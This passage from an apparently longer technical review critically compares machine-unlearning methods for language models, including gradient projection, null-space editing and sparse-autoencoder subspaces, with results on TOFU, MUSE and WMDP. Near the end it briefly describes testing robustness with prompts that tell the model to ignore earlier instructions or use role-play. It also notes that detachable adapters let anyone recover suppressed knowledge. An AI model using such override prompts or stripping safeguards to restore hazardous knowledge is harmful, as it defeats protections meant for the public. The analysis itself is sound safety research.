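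OrthoGrad also leaves the original weights frozen and trains only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to those weights. Shamsian and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the method by making Whisper-Tiny, a small speech model, forget one speaker. The table gives the percentage of words the model transcribed wrongly, averaged over five speakers. A good result is a low error on the general test and a high error on new recordings of the forgotten speaker.

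| Version | General test | New recordings of the forgotten speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Projection off the average gradient | 29.4 ± 14.1 | 64.3 ± 35.5 |
| Projection off each gradient | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 7.0 |
| Average gradient, adapters only | 41.2 ± 25.7 | 63.3 ± 35.4 |
| Each gradient, adapters only | 16.4 ± 0.3 | 81.2 ± 24.0 |
| Full OrthoGrad | 14.0 ± 0.6 | 98.5 ± 3.3 |

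Without adapters, per-example projection lowered the general error only slightly, but it was more reliable than the averaged version, which worked for some speakers and failed badly for others. Adding adapters greatly improved the per-example version and made the averaged one worse. The low final error therefore depends on combining adapters with per-example projection.

For the tests with few retained images, Shamsian and colleagues made networks forget 5,000 random photographs from ImageNet. Their score is the average of two relative gaps, so zero is ideal. The first is the change in test accuracy. The second is the gap between accuracy on the forgotten photographs and the original test accuracy, which is roughly what a network would achieve on photographs it had never seen. With 10,000 retained photographs, OrthoGrad scored 0.016 on a standard network, and the next best method, which projects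 averaged gradients, scored 0.037. OrthoGrad also had the best score at every retain-set size they tried, from 1,000 to 200,000 photographs. It did less well at forgetting whole classes, scoring 0.021, while a method that weakens the parameters most important to the forget set scored 0.004 without any projection.

Hazardous-knowledge removal looks more like another of Shamsian and colleagues' tests, in which the retained data only resembled the data worth protecting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and took the retained images from ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object. OrthoGrad scored best of all the methods, but test accuracy still fell from 82.0% to about 68% or 69%. A retained example's gradient protects that example, and how well it protects similar examples depends on how alike their gradients are. Wikipedia articles, the usual retain set for WMDP, resemble legitimate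 virology or computer security much less than the ImageNet photographs resembled CIFAR-10.

Another difficulty is that the loss gradients on the retained data vanish when the model already fits those data. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) prove in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that if a model fits all its training data perfectly, updates built from loss gradients only add whatever random noise the method includes. Their method instead keeps updates orthogonal to the gradients of the model's predictions on the retained data, much as Orthogonal Gradient Descent did with the gradients of scores. This works only while the predictions change almost linearly with the parameters, so they add a penalty on large parameter changes. The problem is milder for language models, which seldom predict ordinary text perfectly, but a different form of it appears below.

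Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, replace hard projection with a penalty. Their method trains on the retained data and adds a multiple of cos²ϑ to the loss, where ϑ is the angle between the retain and forget gradients. Training can then trade some overlap for a lower retain loss, which hard projection never allows. They tested it on image generators, and in one test they trained a model to draw labradors when asked for golden retrievers. The two gradients began with a cosine of about 0.8, so hard projection would have kept only 36% of the first-order progress. UNO reduced the cosine within three steps but never brought it to zero, and the model still stopped drawing golden retrievers. On handwritten digits and faces, UNO worked much faster than projecting the averaged gradient. They did not test it on language models.

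### When an update leaves the retained loss unchanged

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GU, which applies gradient projection to language models. GU is an add-on for existing methods that keeps their forget loss, such as NPO or SimNPO, and alters the gradient just before the optimizer uses it.

Its theory starts from T, the subspace spanned by the loss gradients of all the retained examples. A small change Δ to the parameters leaves the loss on every set of retained examples unchanged to first order if and only if Δ is at right angles to T. The gradient of a summed loss is a sum of individual gradients, so it lies in T, and any Δ at right angles to T has a zero dot product with it. Conversely, if the loss on every set is unchanged to first order, this includes sets of one example, so Δ must be at right angles to each individual gradient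 and therefore to everything those gradients span. The result depends on the condition holding for every set, because if only the average loss had to stay the same, updates like (3, 0, 5) in the three-parameter example would also qualify.

Zhou and colleagues then split the forget gradient g_f into a part inside T and a perpendicular part P⊥g_f. They call the length of the part inside T the entanglement of forgetting and retention. For the forget gradient (3, 4) and the protected direction (1, 0), the entanglement is 3. A larger forget gradient has a larger entanglement even if its angle to T is the same. They also prove that, among all steps of a given length that leave the retained losses unchanged to first order, the step opposite to P⊥g_f lowers the forget loss fastest.

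A full GU step also trains on the retained data. Its idealized form is

Δ = −ρ(P⊥g_f + βg_r)

where g_r is the retain gradient, ρ the step size and β a weight. To first order, the forgetting part has no effect on the retained loss and the other part lowers it by ρβ‖g_r‖². What remains is second-order drift, which comes from the curvature of the loss. If C is an upper limit on how fast the retain gradient changes as the parameters move, then

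retained loss after the step ≤ retained loss before − ρβ‖g_r‖² + ½Cρ²(‖P⊥g_f‖² + β²‖g_r‖²)

With β = 0, the retained loss can still rise by up to ½Cρ²‖P⊥g_f‖² per step. Halving the step size cuts this bound to a quarter, but covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the bound on the total rise is halved. With β above zero, the inequality guarantees a lower retained loss if the step is small enough, and how small depends heavily on the retain gradient. For example, with C = 1, β = 1 and a projected forget gradient of length 4, the guarantee holds for step sizes below about 0.12 if the retain gradient has length 1, but only below about 0.001 if it has length 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the model already does well on the retained texts. Zhou and colleagues use the optimizer's usual learning rate as the step size and do not check it against this limit during training.

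The theory has one exception, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If the forget gradient lies wholly inside T, the projected gradient is zero and GU makes no progress. They correctly call this a "fundamental local trade-off", because no method could lower the forget loss to first order without changing some retained loss. Cases close to this exception matter more. If 1% of the forget gradient's squared length lies outside T, GU still makes progress under the theorem, but the forget loss falls at one hundredth of the original rate. Zhou and colleagues report scores before and after adding GU but do not measure entanglement, so their results do not show how close the WMDP cyber texts come to the exception.

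### From the theorem to the optimizer

The equivalence concerns the change training makes to the parameters, but an optimizer such as Adam does not step straight along the gradient. It divides each entry by √v, where v is a running average of that entry's squared values. As the AdamW example in the previous section showed, this division can reintroduce components along the protected directions after projection has removed them from the gradient.

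GU corrects for this by measuring angles in the optimizer's geometry, replacing the dot product aᵀb with aᵀHb, where H is a diagonal matrix of weights taken from Adam. Suppose the retain gradient is (1, 1), the forget gradient is (4, 1), and Adam halves the second entry. Ordinary projection leaves (1.5, −1.5), which Adam turns into (1.5, −0.75). The dot product of this update with (1, 1) is 0.75, so the protection fails. With weights of 1 and ½ in H, the projection leaves (1, −2), which Adam turns into (1, −1), at right angles to the retain gradient.

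H has to match the optimizer for this to work, but the paper defines it in two ways. The comparison of geometries uses entries of 1/√v, which is correct for Adam, but the description of the algorithm uses 1/v. With 1/v, the weights in the example would be 1 and ¼, and the dot product after Adam's rescaling would be −0.6. Adam also averages each gradient with earlier ones, which GU projected when the protected subspace was different. The first-order guarantee is therefore only approximate in practice, even for small steps.

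Using Adam's geometry instead of the ordinary dot product made a modest difference in tests. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned the TOFU biographies, extraction strength on the forgotten authors was 0.39 with SimNPO alone. Adding projection with the ordinary dot product lowered it to 0.21, and using Adam's geometry instead lowered it to 0.17, so most of the gain came from parts of GU other than the choice of geometry.

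The protected subspace is also much smaller than T. For each weight matrix, GU stores a few directions and occasionally adds another, computed in a single pass over a batch of retained texts. Each new direction therefore comes from an averaged gradient, which Shamsian and colleagues found unreliable. GU also projects only the last few layers, the final normalization and the output layer. This limits the extra computation, which added at most 3% to the running time in a test on a 1-billion-parameter model. In that test, storing 1, 8 or 32 directions made no difference to forgetting. Extraction strength on the forgotten authors was 0.12 each time, compared with 0.28 without GU. One direction per matrix is a very small part of T, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the equivalence theorem, which requires the protected subspace to include every retained gradient.

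GU finds these directions using the gradient of a measure of how far the model's predictions on retained texts have moved from the original model's. Before unlearning starts, the two models are identical and this gradient is zero, which is the problem Block and colleagues described. GU therefore has no direction to protect until the model has begun to drift, after which it can resist further drift of the same kind.

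GU's algorithm includes one more step that the main theorem does not cover. Some of the forget gradient inside T might help the retained texts, so GU keeps certain components instead of discarding them. The published rule keeps a component when the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs along that direction, which appears to be the wrong way round. If the forget gradient has component 2 and the retain gradient has component −1, a step against the forget gradient moves the parameters by −2 times the step size, which raises the retained loss by (−1) × (−2) = 2 times the step size. The rule would then keep the components that raise the retained loss, up to half the length of the safe part. In a remark after their proofs, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a rule of this type may forfeit the guarantee on the retained loss.

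GU may still work, but the evidence has to come from the experiments, because the theorem describes a different procedure from the one they tested.

### Gains on TOFU

Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight unlearning methods and tested them on TOFU with three Llama models and forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the invented authors, for 72 comparisons. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model with 5% of the authors forgotten. The value before each arrow is without GU, and the value after it is with GU. Before unlearning, the model had an extraction strength of 0.85 on retained authors and 0.89 on the authors to forget, and a utility of 0.67.

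| Method | Extraction strength, retained authors | Extraction strength, forgotten authors | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.58 |
| CEU | 0.03 → 0.34 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.00 → 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.31 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| NPO | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.06 → 0.06 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| SatImp | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.64 → 0.64 |
| SimNPO | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.63 → 0.67 |
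| UNDIAL | 0.32 → 0.76 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| WGA | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.64 → 0.64 |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained texts. DPO trains the model to prefer a substitute answer. CEU, SatImp, UNDIAL and WGA change the loss or the model's target predictions, for instance by giving some words more weight than others.

Adding GU produced large gains for several methods. UNDIAL kept more than twice as much of the retained biographies and forgot slightly more, and SimNPO improved on all three measures. Without GU, CEU ruined the model, but with it the model remained usable. NPO, the exception in this group, lost some retained knowledge and utility with GU, and its extraction strength on forgotten authors rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.063.

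Across all 72 comparisons, GU improved extraction strength on retained authors in 66 and utility in 62. Forgetting improved in 38, stayed the same in 13 and got worse in 21. Zhou and colleagues also measured privacy by comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten authors. With this measure included, GU made nothing worse in 29 comparisons and improved some measures at the expense of others in the remaining 43. They describe the overall pattern as near-optimal, but by their own count most comparisons had mixed results.

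Projection cannot speed up forgetting at any single step, because it removes part of the forget gradient. The full GU step makes less first-order progress on the forget loss than an unprojected step with the same retain gradient. The improvements in forgetting, such as SimNPO's fall from 0.25 to 0.11, must therefore have another explanation. GU also replaces the ordinary retain gradient with its part inside the small protected subspace, which may make training on the retain data less able to restore the forgotten answers. Or the model may reach a better point after many steps along a different path. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

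TOFU may also be a favourable setting for projection. The forgotten and retained authors have biographies of the same form, so their gradients probably overlap more because of the form of the questions and answers than because of the facts. A method can protect the shared form and still delete the facts about one author. With dual-use knowledge, the facts themselves may be shared.

Low extraction strength is also weak evidence that the knowledge has left the weights. Zhou and colleagues print some of the model's answers to support their view that GU erases facts where SimNPO only rewords them. In one example, the correct answer is *Manual of Mineralogy*, the first book of an invented author. The model answered with a comprehensive guide to geology after SimNPO, and with a guide to geology that introduces "the Earth's Minerals" after SimNPO with GU. They count the second answer as successful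 forgetting, but it is closer to the correct title than the first. The second answer could be a guess from the wording of other questions, or a trace of the deleted biography. The original model had also got the title wrong, so the example is a poor test of forgetting.

On MUSE, a benchmark for deleting books and news articles, GU again helped SimNPO. Extraction strength on the forgotten books fell from 0.14 to 0.08, and word overlap with the correct answers on retained material rose from 0.51 to 0.60. But projection did not prevent gradient difference and CEU from collapsing on the retained book questions, where both scored zero with or without GU.

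### WMDP-Cyber on Zephyr-7B

The only test of GU on hazardous knowledge uses Zephyr-7B and the WMDP cyber questions. The model initially answered 44.5% of these questions correctly and scored 58.5% on MMLU. The middle column gives the change in cyber accuracy as a number of questions out of 1,987.

| Method | Cyber accuracy, % | Change in correct cyber answers | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 24.2 → 23.8 | −9 | 47.7 → 49.4 |
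| CEU | 24.6 → 24.6 | 0 | 26.9 → 26.9 |
| NPO | 34.6 → 36.7 | +42 | 54.2 → 55.2 |
| SatImp | 41.8 → 41.6 | −4 | 56.5 → 56.7 |
| SimNPO | 41.9 → 41.8 | −3 | 56.6 → 56.6 |
| UNDIAL | 38.3 → 37.9 | −8 | 56.0 → 56.1 |
| WGA | 24.6 → 38.2 | +271 | 25.5 → 55.0 |

The results with gradient difference are the best evidence for GU. Cyber accuracy was already at chance level, so the nine lost answers are not meaningful, but MMLU rose by 1.7 points without any return of the cyber knowledge. This is a real but limited improvement in the trade-off. Gradient difference had lowered MMLU by 10.7 points, and GU recovered about 15% of that loss, which leaves the model still badly damaged at 49.4%.

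CEU ruined the model in both versions, and both scores stayed the same. A model that chooses the same letter for every question could produce such scores. The MMLU score of 26.9% is close to chance, although Zhou and colleagues write that no method's MMLU score collapses under GU. On TOFU, GU raised CEU's utility from 0 to 0.63, one of its best results, but this success on invented biographies did not carry over to hazardous knowledge.

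Adding GU to NPO restored some hazardous knowledge along with general knowledge, raising cyber accuracy by 2.1 points to 36.7% and MMLU by 1.0 point to 55.2%. UNDIAL without GU scored 38.3% on cyber and 56.0% on MMLU. NPO with GU lies on the straight line between that result and NPO's without GU. Projection therefore moved NPO along a trade-off that unprojected methods already offered, and weaker unlearning might well have had the same effect.

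Without GU, SatImp and SimNPO each lowered cyber accuracy by less than three points, and adding GU changed each result by only three or four questions. The paper's introduction reports the SimNPO result as a 0.36% reduction in hazardous accuracy without harm to MMLU, but this is a relative figure and amounts to three answers out of 1,987. UNDIAL improved on both measures with GU, but only by eight cyber questions and 0.2 points of MMLU. Chance alone could produce differences of about that size on a test this long.

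WGA shows the largest change with GU, as MMLU rose from 25.5% to 55.0% and cyber accuracy from 24.6% to 38.2%. WGA alone had left a model that could answer hardly any multiple-choice question on any subject, so it had not selectively removed cyber knowledge. The increases are therefore neither a rescue nor a failure to forget. The cyber score measures selective forgetting only with GU, where the method removed about a third of the accuracy above chance. UNDIAL without GU did slightly better, with practically the same cyber accuracy and one more point of MMLU.

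Projection improved the trade-off for methods such as gradient difference, which had already pushed cyber accuracy to chance and was still doing unnecessary damage. For methods such as NPO and WGA, which lowered cyber accuracy while causing general damage, preventing the damage also brought back cyber answers. This could be because much of the effective part of the forget gradient lay in protected directions, or because GU simply made the unlearning weaker. Zhou and colleagues report only one result per method, rather than results at a range of unlearning strengths, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. No method in the table, with or without GU, brought cyber accuracy near chance while keeping MMLU above 50%.

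Zhou and colleagues do not report scores on MMLU's computer security questions separately, so the average may hide damage to legitimate security knowledge. They also do not compare GU with OrthoGrad or the two classifier methods, which they consider too resource-intensive or unsuited to language models. They say that methods based on activation subspaces need too much memory at this scale, though Belieni and colleagues later ran Continual Orthogonal Projection on a moderately sized model.

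The GU paper includes no biology questions or relearning test, even in its appendices. Mandal and Gottwald ran relearning tests on UNO, using image generators. They briefly trained each unlearned model on some of the forgotten images and compared it with a model trained from scratch without them. The generator that had forgotten the digit 1 regained only 27% as much as the model trained from scratch. The generator that had forgotten male faces regained 36% more than its counterpart, which means much of the forgotten knowledge was still in its weights. They ran each test only once. Before relearning, both generators had passed the ordinary test, with almost none of their output showing what they were supposed to have forgotten.

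## Untargeted Unlearning via Null-space-guided Editing

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* introduces Untargeted Unlearning via Null-space-guided Editing (UUE). OrthoGrad and GU remove part of a gradient at every training step, but UUE projects in activation space and calculates the whole change to a layer at once. "Untargeted" means that the developer does not specify what the model should answer in place of the forgotten material. The calculation comes from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, and especially from a method called AlphaEdit.

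### AlphaEdit

Knowledge editing treats part of a language model as a lookup table. Each block of the model contains a feed-forward network, whose last weight matrix W maps an input vector, the key, to an output vector, the value. The key encodes a subject and a relation, such as the latest Olympic Games and their location, and the value encodes the answer. Editing a fact means finding a change Δ such that W + Δ maps the same key to the value for a new answer.

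Earlier editing methods such as MEMIT minimized the sum of two errors, one on the facts to change and one on a sample of facts to keep. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, dropped the second error and used projection instead. They collected the keys of the facts to keep as the columns of a matrix K₀, computed the projection P onto the directions those keys do not use, and allowed only changes of the form ΔP. Then

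(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer returns the old value for every key in K₀, however large Δ is. Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so they estimated K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. They counted a direction as unused if its eigenvalue was below 0.01.

After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Scores on general language tests held steady up to 3,000 edits. But on questions about similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, the share on which the model preferred the true answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT. The 21.6-point drop shows that a general sample of Wikipedia facts does little to protect facts closely related to the edited ones.

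Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, Llama-3-8B preferred the new answer only 49% of the time, no better than chance. By 10,000, its MMLU F1 score had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. They describe the protection as "bounded rather than unconditional". On two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, most edits failed even at 2,000. They suspect that edits to Gemma-2 failed because a normalization step after the feed-forward network rescales them in a way AlphaEdit's linear calculation doesn't account for. They also point out that the guarantee covers only the fixed sample of facts behind K₀. The same restriction applies to UUE.

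Fang and colleagues suggested that null-space projection might also improve a model's safety or its ability in biochemistry without harming its other abilities. Other researchers then used AlphaEdit for unlearning by editing the model to give a refusal or an empty reply in place of the original answer. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* argues that a fixed refusal may only suppress knowledge at the surface, and UUE uses no replacement answer.

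### How UUE changes a model

UUE inserts a square matrix U, the adapter, directly after the feed-forward network in several middle blocks. In Zephyr-7B these are blocks 12 to 18. The adapter multiplies the network's output h by U, and because U starts as the identity matrix, it has no effect at first. All the original weights stay frozen. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the retain set through the original model. At each chosen block, collect the feed-forward outputs, one for each word or word piece, as the columns of a matrix H_R.
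2. Compute the eigenvectors of H_RH_Rᵀ and keep those with eigenvalues below a threshold γ. Let N be the matrix that projects onto them.
3. Run the forget set through the model and collect its outputs as H_F. For each output, search for an addition that makes the model more confident in the original answer. The outputs with these additions form the matrix A_F.
4. Find the change E that minimizes ‖(U + E)H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖E‖², allowing only changes with E = EN.
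5. Add E to the adapter and go on to the next block.

The first term in step 4 pulls each forget activation towards the point opposite its strengthened version. Maximizing the distance from the strengthened version instead would have no stopping point, a flaw shared by gradient ascent. The second term penalizes large changes. The sum has a single exact solution, so this step needs no training, and it took 5.5% of the total running time in a test on a small model. A variant, UUE-L, finds a low-rank change by gradient descent.

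As another illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the feed-forward outputs have two entries, retained texts produce outputs only along (1, 0), and a forget text produces (3, 4). For simplicity, we skip the strengthening, so the target is (−3, −4), and set λ to zero. The adapter must add (−6, −8), but it may respond only to the second entry, which is 4. It therefore adds (−1.5, −2) for each unit of that entry. This moves the forget activation to its target and leaves the retained activation (1, 0) unchanged.

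A forget activation of (4.8, 1.4) has the same length as the first but lies much closer to the protected direction. Gradient projection would remove most of the update. UUE can still move this activation to its exact opposite by adding about (−6.9, −2) for each unit of the second entry, but the size of E rises from 2.5 to 7.1. The penalty λ limits such large changes, so with λ = 4, the first activation moves 80% of the way to its target and the second only 33%.

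### The bound on retained change

An eigenvalue of H_RH_Rᵀ is the sum of the squared retained activity along one direction. E responds only to directions where this sum is below γ, which gives the bound

‖EH_R‖ ≤ √γ ‖E‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With γ = 0.01, a change of size 2.5 can shift the retained activations by at most 0.25, taken over the whole sample, and a change of size 7.1 by at most 0.71. The bound holds for a change of any size, whereas the first-order guarantee behind GU holds only for very small steps. But the size of E is part of the bound, and forget activations close to the protected subspace need a large E. Overlap therefore weakens the protection even when UUE can still reach its targets.

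If the forget activations lie wholly outside the null space, then NH_F = 0. Every permitted change satisfies EH_F = ENH_F, so UUE cannot move these activations, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* states. A developer would have to raise γ, which loosens the bound on the retained texts, or leave the knowledge in the model. The paper does not report how much of the WMDP forget activations lies inside the null space, so it is unclear how close hazardous biology comes to this case.

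The bound also applies to only one block at a time. UUE computes all the projections from the original model. Once block 12 has changed, the later blocks receive slightly different inputs for the retained texts, and the bound does not limit how much these differences grow before they reach the model's answer.

### Removal with a removable adapter

UUE as published suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, however low its WMDP scores are. The whole change is in the adapters, so taking them out restores the original model, including everything it knew about the forget set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* presents this as an advantage because a developer can attach or detach the edit as needed. That is convenient for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but if the weights are published, anyone who downloads the files can delete the adapters and recover the knowledge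 without further training or clever prompting.

Even with the adapters in place, the information may still pass through the model. In the worked example with λ = 0, the edited adapter matrix has an inverse, so the later blocks receive all the information in the original activation, but in a form they were not trained to process. The paper does not examine whether this also holds for the real adapters.

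The paper includes a privacy test, a membership inference attack, on TOFU with the small model Phi-1.5B. The attack uses the probabilities the model gives to the words of a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. On the scale used, a higher score means that the forgotten texts look less like training data. The score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.64 after UUE and 0.61 after RMU. The paper rightly treats this as supplementary evidence, since the attack tests the model only in its current state. The paper has no relearning test, which would train the model further and measure how much knowledge returns. A text can look unlike training data in the attack even if the model would relearn it very quickly.

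### Results on WMDP

For WMDP, the paper describes a retain set of harmless academic texts and Wikitext when it explains the method, but lists only Wikitext in the experimental section. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after UUE.

| Model | Biology | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5B | 53.3 → 40.5 | 33.4 → 28.3 | 43.9 → 41.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 64.5 → 37.0 | 44.5 → 33.8 | 60.8 → 48.7 |
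| Yi-34B-Chat | 75.3 → 45.2 | 49.7 → 27.4 | 72.6 → 71.0 |

On Zephyr-7B, UUE removed about 70% of the above-chance accuracy on biology and 55% on cyber, but it also removed a third on MMLU, which is a large loss for a method designed to protect general knowledge. The result on Yi-34B-Chat looks much better, with cyber accuracy close to chance and a loss of only 1.6 points on MMLU. Biology accuracy stayed at 45.2%, though, which is 20 points above chance, and UUE did not bring it near chance on any of the three models. The paper doesn't explain why the MMLU loss differs so much between models or say which blocks UUE edited in Yi-34B-Chat.

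The paper describes its MMLU score as "focusing on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity" but does not list the subjects. If the score leaves out most other subjects, the 12-point loss on Zephyr-7B measures damage to knowledge of neighbouring fields, and the full MMLU average might fall by less.

In the paper's comparison on Zephyr-7B, UUE has lower biology accuracy and higher MMLU accuracy than RMU. But that RMU run is surprisingly weak, since Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got far better results with RMU on the same model in *KUDA*. They also tested their own method, KUDA, which turns forget activations away from their original direction and projects the updates into an approximate null space of the retain set. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* presents NSRU, which trains low-rank adapters using a similar projection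 and teaches the model to answer each forget query with a prewritten safe reply. The paper reports separate MMLU scores for its biology and cyber results.

| Method on Zephyr-7B | Biology, % | Cyber, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUE | 37.0 | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| RMU, as run for the UUE paper | 40.9 | 30.4 | 42.4 |
| KUDA | 29.9 | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| RMU, as run for the KUDA paper | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
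| NSRU, biology | 27.3 | not given | 56.5 |
| NSRU, cyber | not given | 27.7 | 57.5 |

The better RMU run beats UUE on both hazardous subjects, and its small MMLU loss agrees with what Li and colleagues found, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that UUE improves on RMU for Zephyr-7B. KUDA and the better RMU run perform about equally on this model, so projection gave KUDA little visible advantage over a method that doesn't use it. KUDA's lead was clearer on the newer Qwen3-8B, where it scored 28.4% on biology and 68.9% on MMLU, compared with 36.5% and 60.0% for RMU.

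One likely reason UUE damages retained knowledge so much is that it relies only on the projection and the size penalty, while KUDA and NSRU also train on the retained texts. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* tested the two kinds of protection separately on TOFU. Word overlap with the correct answers to retained questions was 0.96 for the full method, 0.90 without the projection and 0.30 without the retain loss. In that method, at least, training on retained texts protected retained knowledge much more than the projection did.

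NSRU also did little damage to the MMLU subjects closest to the forgotten fields. Accuracy fell from 64.9% to 63.9% on those near biology and from 55.3% to 52.3% on those near cybersecurity. WMDP accuracy stayed low, at most 26.6% on biology and 29.5% on cybersecurity, when the questions were translated or wrapped in prompts meant to get around refusals. But the model had learned to give a set kind of reply to hazardous queries, so the low scores could reflect those replies rather than missing knowledge. The NSRU experiments don't include a relearning test, which could distinguish between the two explanations.

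### The threshold, the projection and the retain set

The ablations of UUE, which change or remove one part of the method at a time, all use TOFU and Phi-1.5B. The model had to forget 1% of the invented authors, or two people, in every ablation except a test of the size penalty, which used 5%. The table shows the effect of the eigenvalue threshold. Overlap is the similarity in wording between the model's answers and the correct ones.

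| Threshold γ | Overlap on forgotten authors | Overlap on retained texts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.332 | 0.923 | 0.521 |
| 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.923 | 0.520 |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.908 | 0.504 |

The changes go in the expected direction but are small for a hundredfold change in γ, which suggests that the projection hardly restricted forgetting on this task. The original model had an overlap of 0.953 on the forgotten authors, and a model retrained without them had 0.438. After UUE, the model's answers were further from the truth than the retrained model's. According to the paper, several of the sample answers are incomplete or incoherent.

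The choice of threshold matters more for hazardous knowledge. In the WMDP experiments of Fang, Zhang and colleagues, forgetting weakened markedly once the threshold fell below a certain value. They attribute this to forgotten and retained knowledge being entangled, and write that a strict projection hinders "thorough removal". Two invented biographies are probably much easier to separate from Wikipedia articles than biology research is, so UUE's results on TOFU are little help in setting the threshold for biology.

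When the UUE team removed the projection by replacing N with the identity matrix, utility and overlap on retained texts both fell substantially. Forgetting did not improve either, since the model's outputs on the forgotten authors became less like those of the retrained model. This is good evidence that projection helps preserve retained knowledge in UUE, but it may not help every method. Fang, Zhang and colleagues compared projection with an ordinary weighted retain loss on WMDP. With KUDA's forget loss, projection raised MMLU from 52.5% to 55.5%, but with RMU's, MMLU went from 51.9% to 51.2%. Hazardous accuracy was about one point lower with projection in both cases.

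The retain set determines what the projection can protect. UUE treats a direction as free if the sampled texts hardly use it, but other texts may depend on it. In the earlier example, the adapter adds (−1.5, −2) for each unit of the second entry. Suppose a harmless article about vaccines is not in the retain set and produces the activation (4, 3). The adapter adds (−4.5, −6), which moves the activation to (−0.5, −3). The shift has length 7.5, while the original activation had length 5. This does not violate the bound, which covers only the sampled texts.

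*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* tested how much coverage UUE needs by gradually reducing the number of Wikitext samples. Utility and overlap on retained texts stayed stable until the sample became very small, then deteriorated, while forgetting hardly changed. The paper concludes that UUE doesn't need exhaustive coverage of general knowledge. That seems reasonable for general knowledge on TOFU, but the experiment varied only the number of encyclopedia passages, and more passages of the same kind would not necessarily reveal the directions that specialist virology or security texts use. The paper warns that updates can damage knowledge in directions the sample leaves unprotected and suggests a stronger size penalty as a safeguard, though this also weakens forgetting.

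Sampling the neighbouring fields has drawbacks too. When Fang, Zhang and colleagues replaced Wikitext with harmless texts related to the forget set, KUDA's biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 32.0% and its MMLU score fell from 57.1% to 54.5%. The rise in biology accuracy fits the view that protecting related texts limits how much the model can forget. The fall in MMLU is harder to interpret because the new retain set lacked the encyclopedia articles that had represented general knowledge.

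### Subspaces from sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features chosen from thousands. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable topic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used such features to choose subspaces for a method called SSPU in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*. They measured how strongly each feature responded to the WMDP cyber forget set and to Wikitext. Features that responded strongly to the cyber texts and much less to Wikitext defined a "relevant" subspace. Those that responded least to the cyber texts defined an "irrelevant" one.

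Training then resembles RMU, except that SSPU pushes forget activations towards a random vector inside the irrelevant subspace and penalizes weight changes outside the relevant subspace. UUE forbids changes along the directions retained texts use, whereas SSPU starts mainly from the directions the forget set uses and only discourages changes elsewhere, so it has no counterpart to UUE's bound. Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to all the forget-relevant directions, but their procedure makes vectors orthogonal only within each subspace, which does not guarantee that the two subspaces are orthogonal to each other.

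On gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 2 billion parameters, SSPU lowered WMDP cyber accuracy from 37.6% to 23.9% and MMLU from 56.8% to 55.6%. RMU reached 27.1% on cyber and 56.0% on MMLU. Both cyber scores are close to guessing, so SSPU's 3.2-point lead reflects little additional forgetting. The more interesting difference is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 43.8% to 42.1% with SSPU and to 39.8% with RMU. Gradient ascent cut GSM8K accuracy to 0.8% but MMLU only to 50.9%. Testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed this near-total loss of an ability that requires the model to write out its reasoning.

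The features also give a rare view of what a method treats as hazardous. The twenty most active on the cyber texts included features for encryption and data security, safety in general, national security, and technology and its applications. Defenders need these subjects as much as attackers do. Wang and colleagues do not report MMLU's computer security score separately, so the damage to legitimate security knowledge is unknown. They also acknowledge that SSPU needs a well-trained sparse autoencoder and does not guarantee that abilities outside the chosen subspace are unaffected.

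The researchers reworded the cyber questions as hypothetical cases, role-play, commands to ignore earlier instructions, and short stories to see whether the answers would come back. SSPU's accuracy stayed at or below 25% on all four. A comparison method, which suppresses a cyber feature while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, rose from 29.9% accuracy on the ordinary questions to between 33% and 42% on the reworded ones. SSPU's change to the weights thus withstood rewording better than the intervention at run time did, but the researchers did not test whether further training would bring the cyber knowledge back.

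## The relearning test of Deeb and Roger

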